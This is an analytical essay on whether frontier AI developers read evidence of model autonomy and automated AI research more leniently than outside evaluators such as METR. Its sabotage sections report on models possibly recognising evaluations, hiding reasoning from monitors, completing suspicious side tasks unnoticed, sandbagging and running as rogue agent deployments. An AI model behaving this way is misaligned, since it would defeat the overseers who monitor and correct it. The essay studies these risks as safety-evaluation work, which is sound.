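# Do frontier AI developers read evidence of AI autonomy more leniently than outside evaluators?

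## What is being judged, who judges it, and what would count as leniency?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each of these three has a safety policy that lists the levels of ability it considers dangerous, called capability thresholds, and each publishes its verdicts on whether its models have reached them. Some thresholds concern biological weapons or hacking. Others concern autonomy, which here means a model's ability to work for long stretches without people, to copy itself to new machines and keep running there, or to do the research that companies use to build better models.

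If OpenAI found that a model had reached its top threshold for automated AI research, its own policy would require it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company that would have to halt also chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, and critics suspect that it gives itself the benefit of the doubt. Outside bodies sometimes examine the same models and publish their own judgments, so this suspicion can be tested, at least in principle. A reading of the evidence is lenient if it puts risk or capability lower than another competent reader would, given the same evidence and, most importantly, the same threshold.

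### The evidence

The best-known measurements come from task suites. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposes summarizing the results as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. This means that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about that long, not that it worked for nearly five hours.

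A model's time horizon depends on which tasks are in the test suite. Models do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and these are also the easiest to collect. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports new results from METR's tests, which were updated to include longer and more open-ended work. One task was to design a new evaluation of AI models, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Readers can therefore cite METR's time horizon as evidence of fast progress towards automated research, or its open-ended tasks as evidence that a gap remains.

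Self-replication tests are harder to stage. OpenAI defines autonomous replication and adaptation as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and gather the resources to keep going, along with a readiness to break the law in ways that cause severe harm. Nobody can responsibly release a model to see whether it spreads, so testers give it separate parts of the task in a closed environment, such as renting a server or copying a set of weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another machine and running them. A model that completes every part might still be unable to combine them in the real world, where people would be trying to stop it. The testers may also have set the model up badly, which could make it fail a part it is capable of completing.

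Companies also learn from their own employees, who use new models in research before anyone else does. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about fifteen employees. Surveys cover parts of research that no benchmark does, such as deciding what to try next. But employees have to estimate how fast they would work without AI, which they no longer observe.

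A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into one score, so that analysts can plot progress over time and see whether it speeds up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI. METR used the AECI to estimate that Anthropic's scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This estimate measures acceleration and does not by itself show that AI caused it. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called that figure a guess.

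Finally, internal usage data record how much of a company's work its models do and how much computing power they use to do it. Outsiders seldom see these data, though METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how METR obtained nonpublic information about internal use at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Heavy use shows that employees hand work over to the models, but it does not necessarily mean that research moves faster, because a company can generate a great deal of code and then have to wait for experiments to finish.

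### The thresholds

Evidence of autonomy affects a verdict only as far as it bears on the wording of a threshold, and the companies word their thresholds differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, the fourth revision since February, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. One is that Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. The other is that Anthropic observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. The doubling is relative to both the fastest extended progress the company has seen without much help from AI and the rate it would otherwise expect.

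Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as would previously have taken two. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in an ordinary year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows 9-fold. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81, so a year of doubled progress means growth of about 81-fold rather than 18-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the input need not give twice the progress.

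OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if its effect matches giving "every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months running, it produces a generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a comparable pair of levels in 2025, one for substantially accelerating AI development and one for fully automating a research team's work.

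OpenAI has no such levels for self-replication. In 2025 it split its older model autonomy category into three. Only self-improvement kept its thresholds, while self-replication and long-range autonomy became research topics. A comparison of verdicts therefore has to rely on automated AI research, where verdicts exist.

A rule-out is a developer's published conclusion that a model has not reached a threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for two models released in November, contains both a crossing and a rule-out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the passage in which OpenAI concludes that GPT-6.2 Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol does not.

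The two companies also rule out a capability in different ways. OpenAI sets thresholds for its automated tests in advance. If a model stays below them, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action, although it may also weigh other evidence or order a deeper study. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will settle the question, and relies on a written argument instead. An outsider can check a score against a threshold, but has to assess an argument step by step and may find more points to dispute.

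### The outside readers

Besides running task suites, METR gained access to the most capable internal models at four companies for its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026. It concluded that AI agents there plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. In November, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce also began work inside OpenAI covering alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

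The UK and US governments have their own testers: the UK AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the US Department of Commerce. The UK institute runs frontier models through tests it built itself. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, December 2026) reported that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". That test measured hacking, not autonomy, but the result shows that outsiders can underrate a model too.

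Neither government body is listed as a tester of automated research for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. A forum post, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, goes through the model's system card category by category. CAISI and a specialist firm tested for biological risk; CAISI, the UK institute and another firm tested for hacking; Apollo Research tested for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The post lists no outside evaluator for self-improvement. It is a polemic for independent evaluation, but its count of evaluators is a matter of record. If no outsider has judged the model against the threshold, there is no matched case, meaning a pair of published judgments on the same model and threshold.

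Epoch AI seldom judges whether a model has crossed anyone's threshold, but its measurements are relevant to that judgment. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two models at the top of its capabilities index (ECI). This result complicates any inference from rising ECI scores that a model could replace a whole research staff.

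Raters, by contrast, grade the companies' policies and documents and run no tests. One rater, AI Lab Watch, judged in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement was not set too high, since models below it "aren't scary in this category". That is an opinion about where the threshold should be, and a rater can hold it without having any view on whether a given model reaches it.

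### Four levels of disagreement

When a developer and an outsider disagree in public, the quarrel may sit at any of four levels, and it helps to know which.

The disagreement may be about the data, because the two sides have different facts or dispute whether a measurement is sound. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) rests largely on material that the public cannot see, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less sure of its conclusion in the private version of its August risk report than in the public one. A critic who had read only the public version would therefore have different evidence from an evaluator who had read both.

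The judgement may be about the argument that leads from data to conclusion. The AECI estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different ways of analysing the benchmarks. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. People can agree on the numbers and still prefer different explanations. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

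Developers and outside evaluators may disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when they agree about the risk it poses. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

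The disagreement may also be about how to respond to a finding. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, accepted OpenAI's verdict that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High and gave the company credit for admitting it. He objected to OpenAI's response. He called the extra monitoring and alignment checks "not nothing", but did not expect them to be enough when it mattered most. His complaint is therefore not evidence that OpenAI reads its tests leniently.

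### Different verdicts without leniency

A developer and an outside evaluator can be equally careful and still reach opposite verdicts, because they may have different evidence. A company sees its models fail every day at work that no outsider observes, and it may be right to rate them lower for that reason. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

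They may also be applying different thresholds. A company whose progress has exactly doubled because of automation has crossed Anthropic's threshold as worded, but it is far from meeting OpenAI's speed condition for Critical, which is a fivefold speedup. OpenAI's illustration is a generation of improvement in four weeks, which implies twenty weeks in 2024, and a company at twice the 2024 pace would still need ten. A critic may well object that fivefold is too lax. That objection would be to where OpenAI set its threshold, and it could be fair even if OpenAI read every test result candidly.

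The subtlest difference is in the burden of proof, which determines the verdict when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI has applied it in two ways under the same framework. For the committee's ordinary rule-out, scores below the pass marks can be enough. But when OpenAI announced a possible jump in a new model's hacking ability, it said it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", treating doubt as a reason for caution. Anthropic's threshold combines two standards, since the company must observe or expect the doubling but need only find it *plausible* that automation is behind it. The choice of standard can decide the outcome when the estimate is, say, 1.9 with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, because the best guess is under two but values over two are well within the interval.

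A developer and an outside evaluator can disagree in public even when they read the evidence alike. Suppose both study the same evidence, apply the same threshold, and estimate a 20% chance that a model has crossed it. The developer declares a crossing only if the chance is above 50%, so it announces that the model has not crossed the threshold. The evaluator considers a crossing ruled out only if the chance is below 5%, so it replies that the developer has failed to rule one out. Any shared estimate between 5% and 50% would lead to the same disagreement.

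Such cut-offs depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *F* be the harm from a false alarm, *M* the harm from missing a real crossing, and *p* the chance that the model has crossed. Treating the model as safe causes an average harm of *pM*, and treating it as dangerous causes an average harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. Caution therefore does less harm on average once *p* exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). A cut-off of 50% suits someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, while 5% suits someone who thinks a missed crossing is nineteen times worse than a false alarm. The developer and the evaluator in the example disagree about how bad the mistakes are, and further testing of the model would not settle that.

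Matching verdicts can also hide leniency. If the developer puts the chance at 10% and the evaluator puts it at 40% from the same evidence, and both use the 50% rule, they reach the same verdict even though the developer has read the evidence far more leniently. Counting only conflicting verdicts would miss this leniency, and would wrongly find leniency in the first example. To tell the two cases apart, we need each side's probabilities, or at least enough of its reasoning to reconstruct them, and companies rarely publish either.

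None of this excuses a company that picks a convenient cut-off. If a company states that it will wait for 50% before acting on a possible catastrophe, outsiders can criticise that rule before any model has been tested. Moving the cut-off from case to case so that doubt always favours the company would be worse, and outsiders could not detect it from a single verdict.

### What "systematic" adds

Leniency is systematic if the gaps run in one direction, over many matched cases and at several developers. Direction matters because honest readers also disagree about ambiguous evidence. If the gaps were only noise, the developer would be more lenient than the outside evaluator in about half of cases, and would be more lenient in three cases in a row one time in eight. Statistical analysis can determine how many cases would be enough. Several developers are needed because a run of gaps at one company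 may reflect its habits or how it happened to word a threshold, and would be weak evidence about the industry.

A fair comparison also has to include cases that count against the claim. Sometimes a developer makes a precautionary designation, treating a model as having crossed a threshold when the evidence is inconclusive, and sometimes an outside evaluator finds less capability than the company reported. Leaving these cases out would make developers look biased whether or not they were. A consistent gap between companies and evaluators would show that they read evidence differently, but it could arise because the evaluators are too easily alarmed. Finding out which group was right requires later evidence, such as what the model did in its first few months of use.

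## Did METR accept Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research?

METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, automating research was very low. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR also stated what it would probably have concluded from that evidence alone, so we can check whether Anthropic read the evidence more leniently, even though both reached the same conclusion.

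### Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats automated research as one of four catastrophic risks. Anthropic worries that AI could speed up fields such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself so much that power shifts abruptly within or between countries, or that models with dangerous goals of their own gain control of new technology. It considers such harm plausible once AI can automate nearly everything people do to advance research in these fields.

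Anthropic then reasoned that because AI research is the field it understands best, progress there can serve as an early sign of what models can do elsewhere. It said Opus 4.6 could not yet perform at the level of an entry-level researcher or engineer at the company, and that a model that cannot do the most junior research job is a long way from doing all of them. It therefore judged the risk to be very low, and said its other models were weaker still. It thought the risk would also be very low if every AI developer had similar models and practices.

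Anthropic's case depends mostly on the claim about entry-level researchers, which Anthropic had examined more closely in the model's system card. The threshold used there, AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. It was older and lower than Anthropic's current threshold, which is whether models could replace the entire research staff.

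Anthropic had built tests to rule out AI R&D-4, but Opus 4.6 scored too high for them to do so. In one suite, a model has to improve machine-learning code or train small models, and Opus 4.6 beat the pass marks on most tasks. On one of these, it made a piece of low-level code 427 times faster with an experimental setup and 190 times faster with the standard one. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours for a 300-fold speedup. A second suite was modelled on the work of Anthropic's own researchers, and the company was confident that any model scoring below 0.6 was not at the threshold. Opus 4.6 scored 0.61, and its predecessor had already scored 0.604. Opus 4.6 stayed just under the pass mark on a set of hard software problems, solving 21 of 45 on average, but that benchmark was for an easier checkpoint whose safety requirements Anthropic had already met.

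Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests were saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them, and no longer helped to rule anything out. In internal use, Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. A plot of the company's progress over time also looked "relatively steady", though Anthropic had low confidence in it. But Anthropic based its determination "primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff".

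### The survey

Anthropic asked sixteen members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. It had reason to, because several seemed to have contradicted themselves, for example by also answering that the model probably could not handle a week-long task even with human help. According to the company, each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. In the Risk Report, Anthropic wrote only that "none of the participants" believed the model met the threshold.

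In their comments, several respondents thought that Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" for entry-level work. But staff also found that it lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new. Their estimates of how much the model raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling.

Anthropic had set no pass mark for the survey in advance. It wrote that it would broadly expect a model at the threshold to receive "many affirmative responses" across most or all areas of its research. Without a pass mark, it is unclear whether the five affirmative responses out of sixteen in the first round counted as "many".

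### METR's objections

METR began its formal review on March 6, when Anthropic gave it a nonpublic document that included the survey questions and details of the follow-up. Its most telling objection was that the answer options did not separate low probabilities from moderate ones. On the crucial question, the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who put the chance at 45% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at one in ten thousand. If all sixteen had put it at 45%, which would have been alarming, Anthropic could still have reported the same result of none out of sixteen. The question can show that staff thought the model more likely to be below the threshold than above it, but not that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

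The small sample adds to the uncertainty, though METR considered this a minor issue. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff believed that the model could do the job, a random sample of sixteen would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

The survey's wording may also have nudged employees towards ruling out ASL-4, Anthropic's name for the stricter set of safeguards at stake. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and began by telling employees that their answers would help to rule that level "out or in". The table containing the crucial question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this could anchor employees towards understating what the model could do. It rated this fault as minor too, and nobody knows whether it changed any answers.

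Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied more risk, so it could discover that someone had overrated the model by mistake, but not that someone had underrated it. METR also noted that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though the summaries it received gave it no reason to think that the pressure had been strong in this case.

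Correspondence between the two organisations then revealed a clearer error. One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing answer as a no. METR considered the published result inaccurate. An accurate version would have reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50%, four of them only after the follow-up, and that one had not answered directly.

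METR also doubted that employees can judge such matters well, because its own earlier trial had shown that developers are bad at estimating how AI affects their speed. It was especially sceptical that people who had spent little time with a model could judge how much more it could do with better tooling.

METR had two other objections that would apply even if the survey had been perfect. One was that Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for other fields without arguing that automation would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this assumption was likely correct but wanted Anthropic to justify it, ideally by comparing models with human experts in each field.

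The more serious gap is that Anthropic argued almost entirely about full automation, while AI could speed research up enormously before it replaces the researchers. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the direction of the work. Anthropic's own recommendations for the industry cover this case, since they apply to AI that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The company concluded that its models did not meet this description, but its main evidence on acceleration was the progress plot, in which it had low confidence. The employees' median estimate, a doubling of their own productivity, is in some tension with that plot. Doubled productivity need not mean doubled progress, but Anthropic should have addressed the estimate in its argument.

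METR rated its agreement with five of Anthropic's main claims. It agreed with four, including the claim that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. It answered "Uncertain" on the fifth, that this was enough to consider the risk low.

### The two versions of the review

METR wrote two versions of its assessment because it expected Anthropic to correct the Risk Report. It sent both to the company on April 27, under a pilot arrangement that gave Anthropic a veto over publication. The original version assesses the Risk Report as it stood that day, and the updated one assumes the corrections have been made. METR (2026) published a summary with them, which recommended that readers use the original.

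METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one respondent had never directly put the chance below 50%, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improvements the survey had asked about. Leaving that word out had made the result look slightly stronger, because someone who doubts that modest improvements would be enough may still believe that large ones would.

METR assumed Anthropic would make these changes, so it dropped one significant issue and one minor one and had no remaining complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence. The changes would make Anthropic's description of the survey accurate, but would not make the survey better evidence. METR's updated version kept four significant issues and three minor ones: the coarse answer scale, doubts about how well calibrated staff were, the use of a proxy without an argument for it, the neglect of partial automation,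 the follow-up, the framing and the sample size.

### Why METR agreed anyway

Based on the original Risk Report alone, METR "would likely disagree" with its conclusion. Anthropic had also privately given METR information including an analysis of internal use, results from a capabilities index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this was meaningful evidence of lower risk, but it still needed evidence from outside the company. It relied on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 substantially automating a dangerous field of science.

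The evaluations set only a loose limit on what the model could do. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's task suite contained 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, someone replying from METR's side conceded that the model's real time horizon was beyond what the suite could measure accurately. METR also drew on early results from MirrorCode, a project it developed with Epoch AI. Rein (2026) presented them in *MirrorCode* as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks.

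A model could produce all these results and still be unable to run a research project. The same is true of Anthropic's own saturated tests, which the company had stopped using to rule out that ability. METR's task suite was also nearly saturated.

The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the lack of public reports. This is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could not replace researchers wholesale, because some of its many users would very probably have noticed within a few months if it could. It is weaker evidence against a large acceleration inside Anthropic, the possibility that METR had criticised the company for overlooking, because outsiders would find that much harder to see. METR did see some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for acceleration, so it could judge this better than its readers can.

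Evidence from months of public use also comes too late to guide a release decision like the one in February. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and METR noted that neither the Risk Report nor the review applied to that model.

### Leniency in the argument

METR and Anthropic both thought the risk was very low. But METR judged that the evidence in the Risk Report, taken alone, would probably have led it to a less reassuring conclusion than Anthropic's. Anthropic therefore read the published evidence more leniently than METR did.

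The direction of the faults supports this. The coarse scale, the framing, the one-sided follow-up, the miscounted answer, the missing "modest" and the neglect of partial automation all made, or could have made, the risk look smaller. Careless but unbiased work should also have produced some mistakes that made the model look more dangerous than it was. But five of the six faults come from one survey, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. METR was also checking an argument for low risk, so it was more likely to notice faults that favored that argument.

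It is harder to say whether Anthropic read *all* of its evidence leniently. Its staff worked with the model every day and had seen it fail in ways that the Risk Report's tables don't show. METR saw some of this private evidence and moved partway towards Anthropic's view. The company's confidence in February may have been a fair reading of evidence it never wrote down. If so, its mistake was publishing an argument too weak to support its confidence, rather than misjudging the risk. That is still a real fault in a document meant to let outsiders check the company's reasoning.

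Anthropic's openness elsewhere makes a deliberate slant less likely. In the system card, Anthropic published the survey's first answers, called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone". Because of that doubt, it wrote the sabotage risk report it had promised for models that reached the threshold. Anthropic also gave METR the details that exposed the miscount.

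In its Risk Report, published the same month, Anthropic described the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. The two descriptions are compatible, because the system card expresses doubt about a junior researcher's job, while the Risk Report expresses confidence about research as a whole. The Risk Report acknowledged that Opus 4.6 was harder to rule out than past models, but it did not mention that five of the sixteen employees had at first given the opposite answer.

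### The sabotage reviews

METR had already reviewed two other Anthropic reports, both about the risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model with access to an organisation's systems acts on its own in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by tampering with safety research. The verdicts depend partly on autonomy, since a model that cannot carry out long plans unaided has fewer ways to do serious damage.

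The earlier of the two, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic presented it as practice for obligations it might later place on itself. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the risk was very low, and this time it found the report's evidence "rigorous enough in total" to support that conclusion. METR thought some of the reasoning was overconfident, particularly the claim that Opus 4 could not hide its intentions, but the limits on the model's abilities were easy to demonstrate. Anthropic argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, and METR had only minor objections. It thought a very expensive setup might get reliable hour-long work out of Opus 4, but that this would still be far below the ability needed for serious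 sabotage.

METR warned in the same review that future rule-outs would need harder tests, able to set an upper limit on models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours. Four months later, Anthropic was relying on the staff survey instead. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), which covers Opus 4.6, again accepts that the risk was "very low but not negligible". One of its two main objections is that Anthropic offered very little evidence for an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities. METR did not think that a small employee survey "would reliably catch concerning emerging capabilities", and believed better tests were still feasible. The other objection is that Opus 4.6 might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring. Here too METR would have been less confident without the weeks of public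 use without a major incident.

Anthropic reached the same verdict on sabotage from one model to the next, even though its evidence about the models' abilities became weaker. This could have happened without any bias, if the models were becoming too capable for their tests. But the weaker evidence should have made Anthropic less sure of its verdict, and the confidence it stated in the Risk Report hardly changed.

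An evaluator can also repeat a developer's mistake, as METR did in its March review. METR objected that "0 of 16" overstated the survey result, because five people had first answered positively. It then wrote that all five had changed their answers to negative ones, but found out during the next review that this was false. Like the public, METR had relied on Anthropic's account of the follow-up.

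Anthropic revised both sabotage reports in response to METR's comments, so the number of faults depends on the version. The 2025 review lists three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and seventeen in an earlier draft. METR's review of the March 3 version of the Opus 4.6 report omits two significant issues and six minor ones that it raised about the February 11 version. The first versions are better evidence of how Anthropic reads its results before outsiders object, while the final versions show how far apart the two sides were after months of discussion.

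Some of Anthropic's corrections made the risk look larger and others made it look smaller. In 2025 Anthropic initially told METR that it had put negligible training pressure on its models' written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to leave unwelcome reasoning out of the text that monitors read. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. In 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at doing suspicious side tasks unnoticed during ordinary work. It later told METR that the experiments had been flawed and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. The correction made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

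## Had Anthropic's mid-2026 models already reached its early warning threshold?

Anthropic and METR gave different answers about the models Anthropic had on July 15, 2026, based on almost the same numbers. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR read a private version of the same report and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research, which it reaches when AI doubles the pace of progress. This is close to an ideal matched case because both organisations knew the private figures and applied Anthropic's rule, although Anthropic had reworded that rule only a week before July 15.

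### Three versions of the threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February 24, a model reached the threshold if it was capable of compressing two years of AI progress into one, with the pace of 2018 to 2024 as the fixed baseline. Anthropic did not explain how tests of a single model could show its effect on the pace of the whole field.

On April 2, Anthropic replaced this with a test of the pace of progress itself. The threshold would now be met if Anthropic observed or expected progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and found it plausible that automation was a substantial cause, so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". The same revision added the other way to meet the threshold, a set of models that could replace the entire research staff. Anthropic described its April changes as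 "mostly clarificatory" but admitted that some of the changes to this threshold were substantive.

The current wording dates from July 8. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company has observed without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. Further acceleration must now seem likely, whereas in April it only had to be possible.

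In April, the condition was that the current pace of progress be at least twice the pace Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Since July, the current pace must also be at least twice Anthropic's fastest earlier pace, which makes the condition stricter. Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 1, progress would have slowed to 0.9 without AI, and the actual pace is 1.9. This meets the April condition, because 1.9 is more than twice 0.9, but not the July condition, because 1.9 is less than twice 1.

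Anthropic explained the change with a hypothetical case in which AI greatly sped up research but other sources of progress ran out, so the overall pace stayed constant or even fell. It concluded that this would not cross the threshold, because the two effects might keep cancelling each other out. The threshold was meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better AI at an ever faster pace.

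This reason is coherent, but an early warning should arguably apply to a company that owes half its progress to AI. Such a company has already handed over much of its research, and its pace could jump as soon as the other obstacles eased. The July revision made the rule clearer, but it did so by excluding a case that the April wording would have included, which made the threshold harder to reach and therefore more lenient toward Anthropic.

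The comparison with February is more mixed. If Anthropic measures its fastest earlier pace over the same years as the old average, the new standard is at least as high as the old one, because the fastest pace cannot be slower than the average. But a crossing is also easier to declare now, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and find AI's role plausible.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that if a model technically crosses a threshold in a way that looks harmless, he expects a company "to modify their threshold or find some other way to ignore this event". If a model is obviously dangerous but falls just outside the threshold's wording, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when a crossing seems not to count, because agreeing on a rule in advance is meant to prevent rationalisation under the pressure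 of a release.

The timing of the July revision fits the theory, since Anthropic changed the threshold as its models were approaching it. But Mowshowitz did not object to this particular change, and found the new wording "harder to parse but fine". There is also no public evidence that a model had crossed the April threshold when Anthropic replaced it. In its August statement, Anthropic still used the April comparison, measuring its pace against what it would have been without AI, and put the speedup below a factor of two. If that was its honest estimate, it would have reached the same conclusion under the old rule.

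### What a crossing would have required

Anthropic had reason to prefer finding that its models had not yet reached the threshold, because it planned to finish several safeguards by the time they did. These included ambitious security projects, logs of all critical development work that AI would search for threats, and a team that could find more weaknesses in the company's safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was not close to finishing them all.

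Crossing the threshold would also have made Anthropic's models "highly capable" under its policy, which carries further obligations. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have such a model, it would have to delay development as needed until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. It would also have to obtain an outside review of any risk report whose public version left out important information. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic itself concludes that it has crossed the threshold, so a company that read its evidence too leniently would also free itself from the duty to have an outsider check that reading. METR reviewed this report anyway.

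### The August Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, covering February to July. It described the company's models as they stood on July 15, 30 days earlier, the longest gap the revised policy allows. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observed that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but with "noticeably less conviction", because its best task-based tests were saturated.

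The strongest model in the report was Model 2, which Anthropic kept for internal use. The company described it as somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, but said the jump was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 scored 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capabilities index, a gap that Mowshowitz equated with about a month of progress. He suspected that the score understated the model's abilities, because Anthropic might not have bothered to give an internal research tool a wide range of general skills.

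Model 2's lead was larger on CoBench, a test of the other route to the threshold. In CoBench, a model has to find the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably. Of the rest, Mythos Preview solved 54.8%, Mythos 5 50.3% and Model 2 62.8%. Anthropic thought that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This was a clearer argument than the February staff survey, because it gave outsiders a score and a pass mark. It supports the conclusion that Anthropic's models could not replace all its researchers. METR had accepted that conclusion for Opus 4.6, and Mowshowitz accepted it here too. But diagnosing a known problem is only one part of research, and the score does not measure how much faster people work with the model's help.

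Anthropic also addressed two gaps that METR (2026) had found in the February argument by considering acceleration short of full automation and looking at fields other than AI. One person it interviewed about robotics estimated that AI had sped up research in that field by 10%, and physical bottlenecks limited the effect in biotechnology. This evidence is thin, but it supports the assumption that AI research would speed up before other fields.

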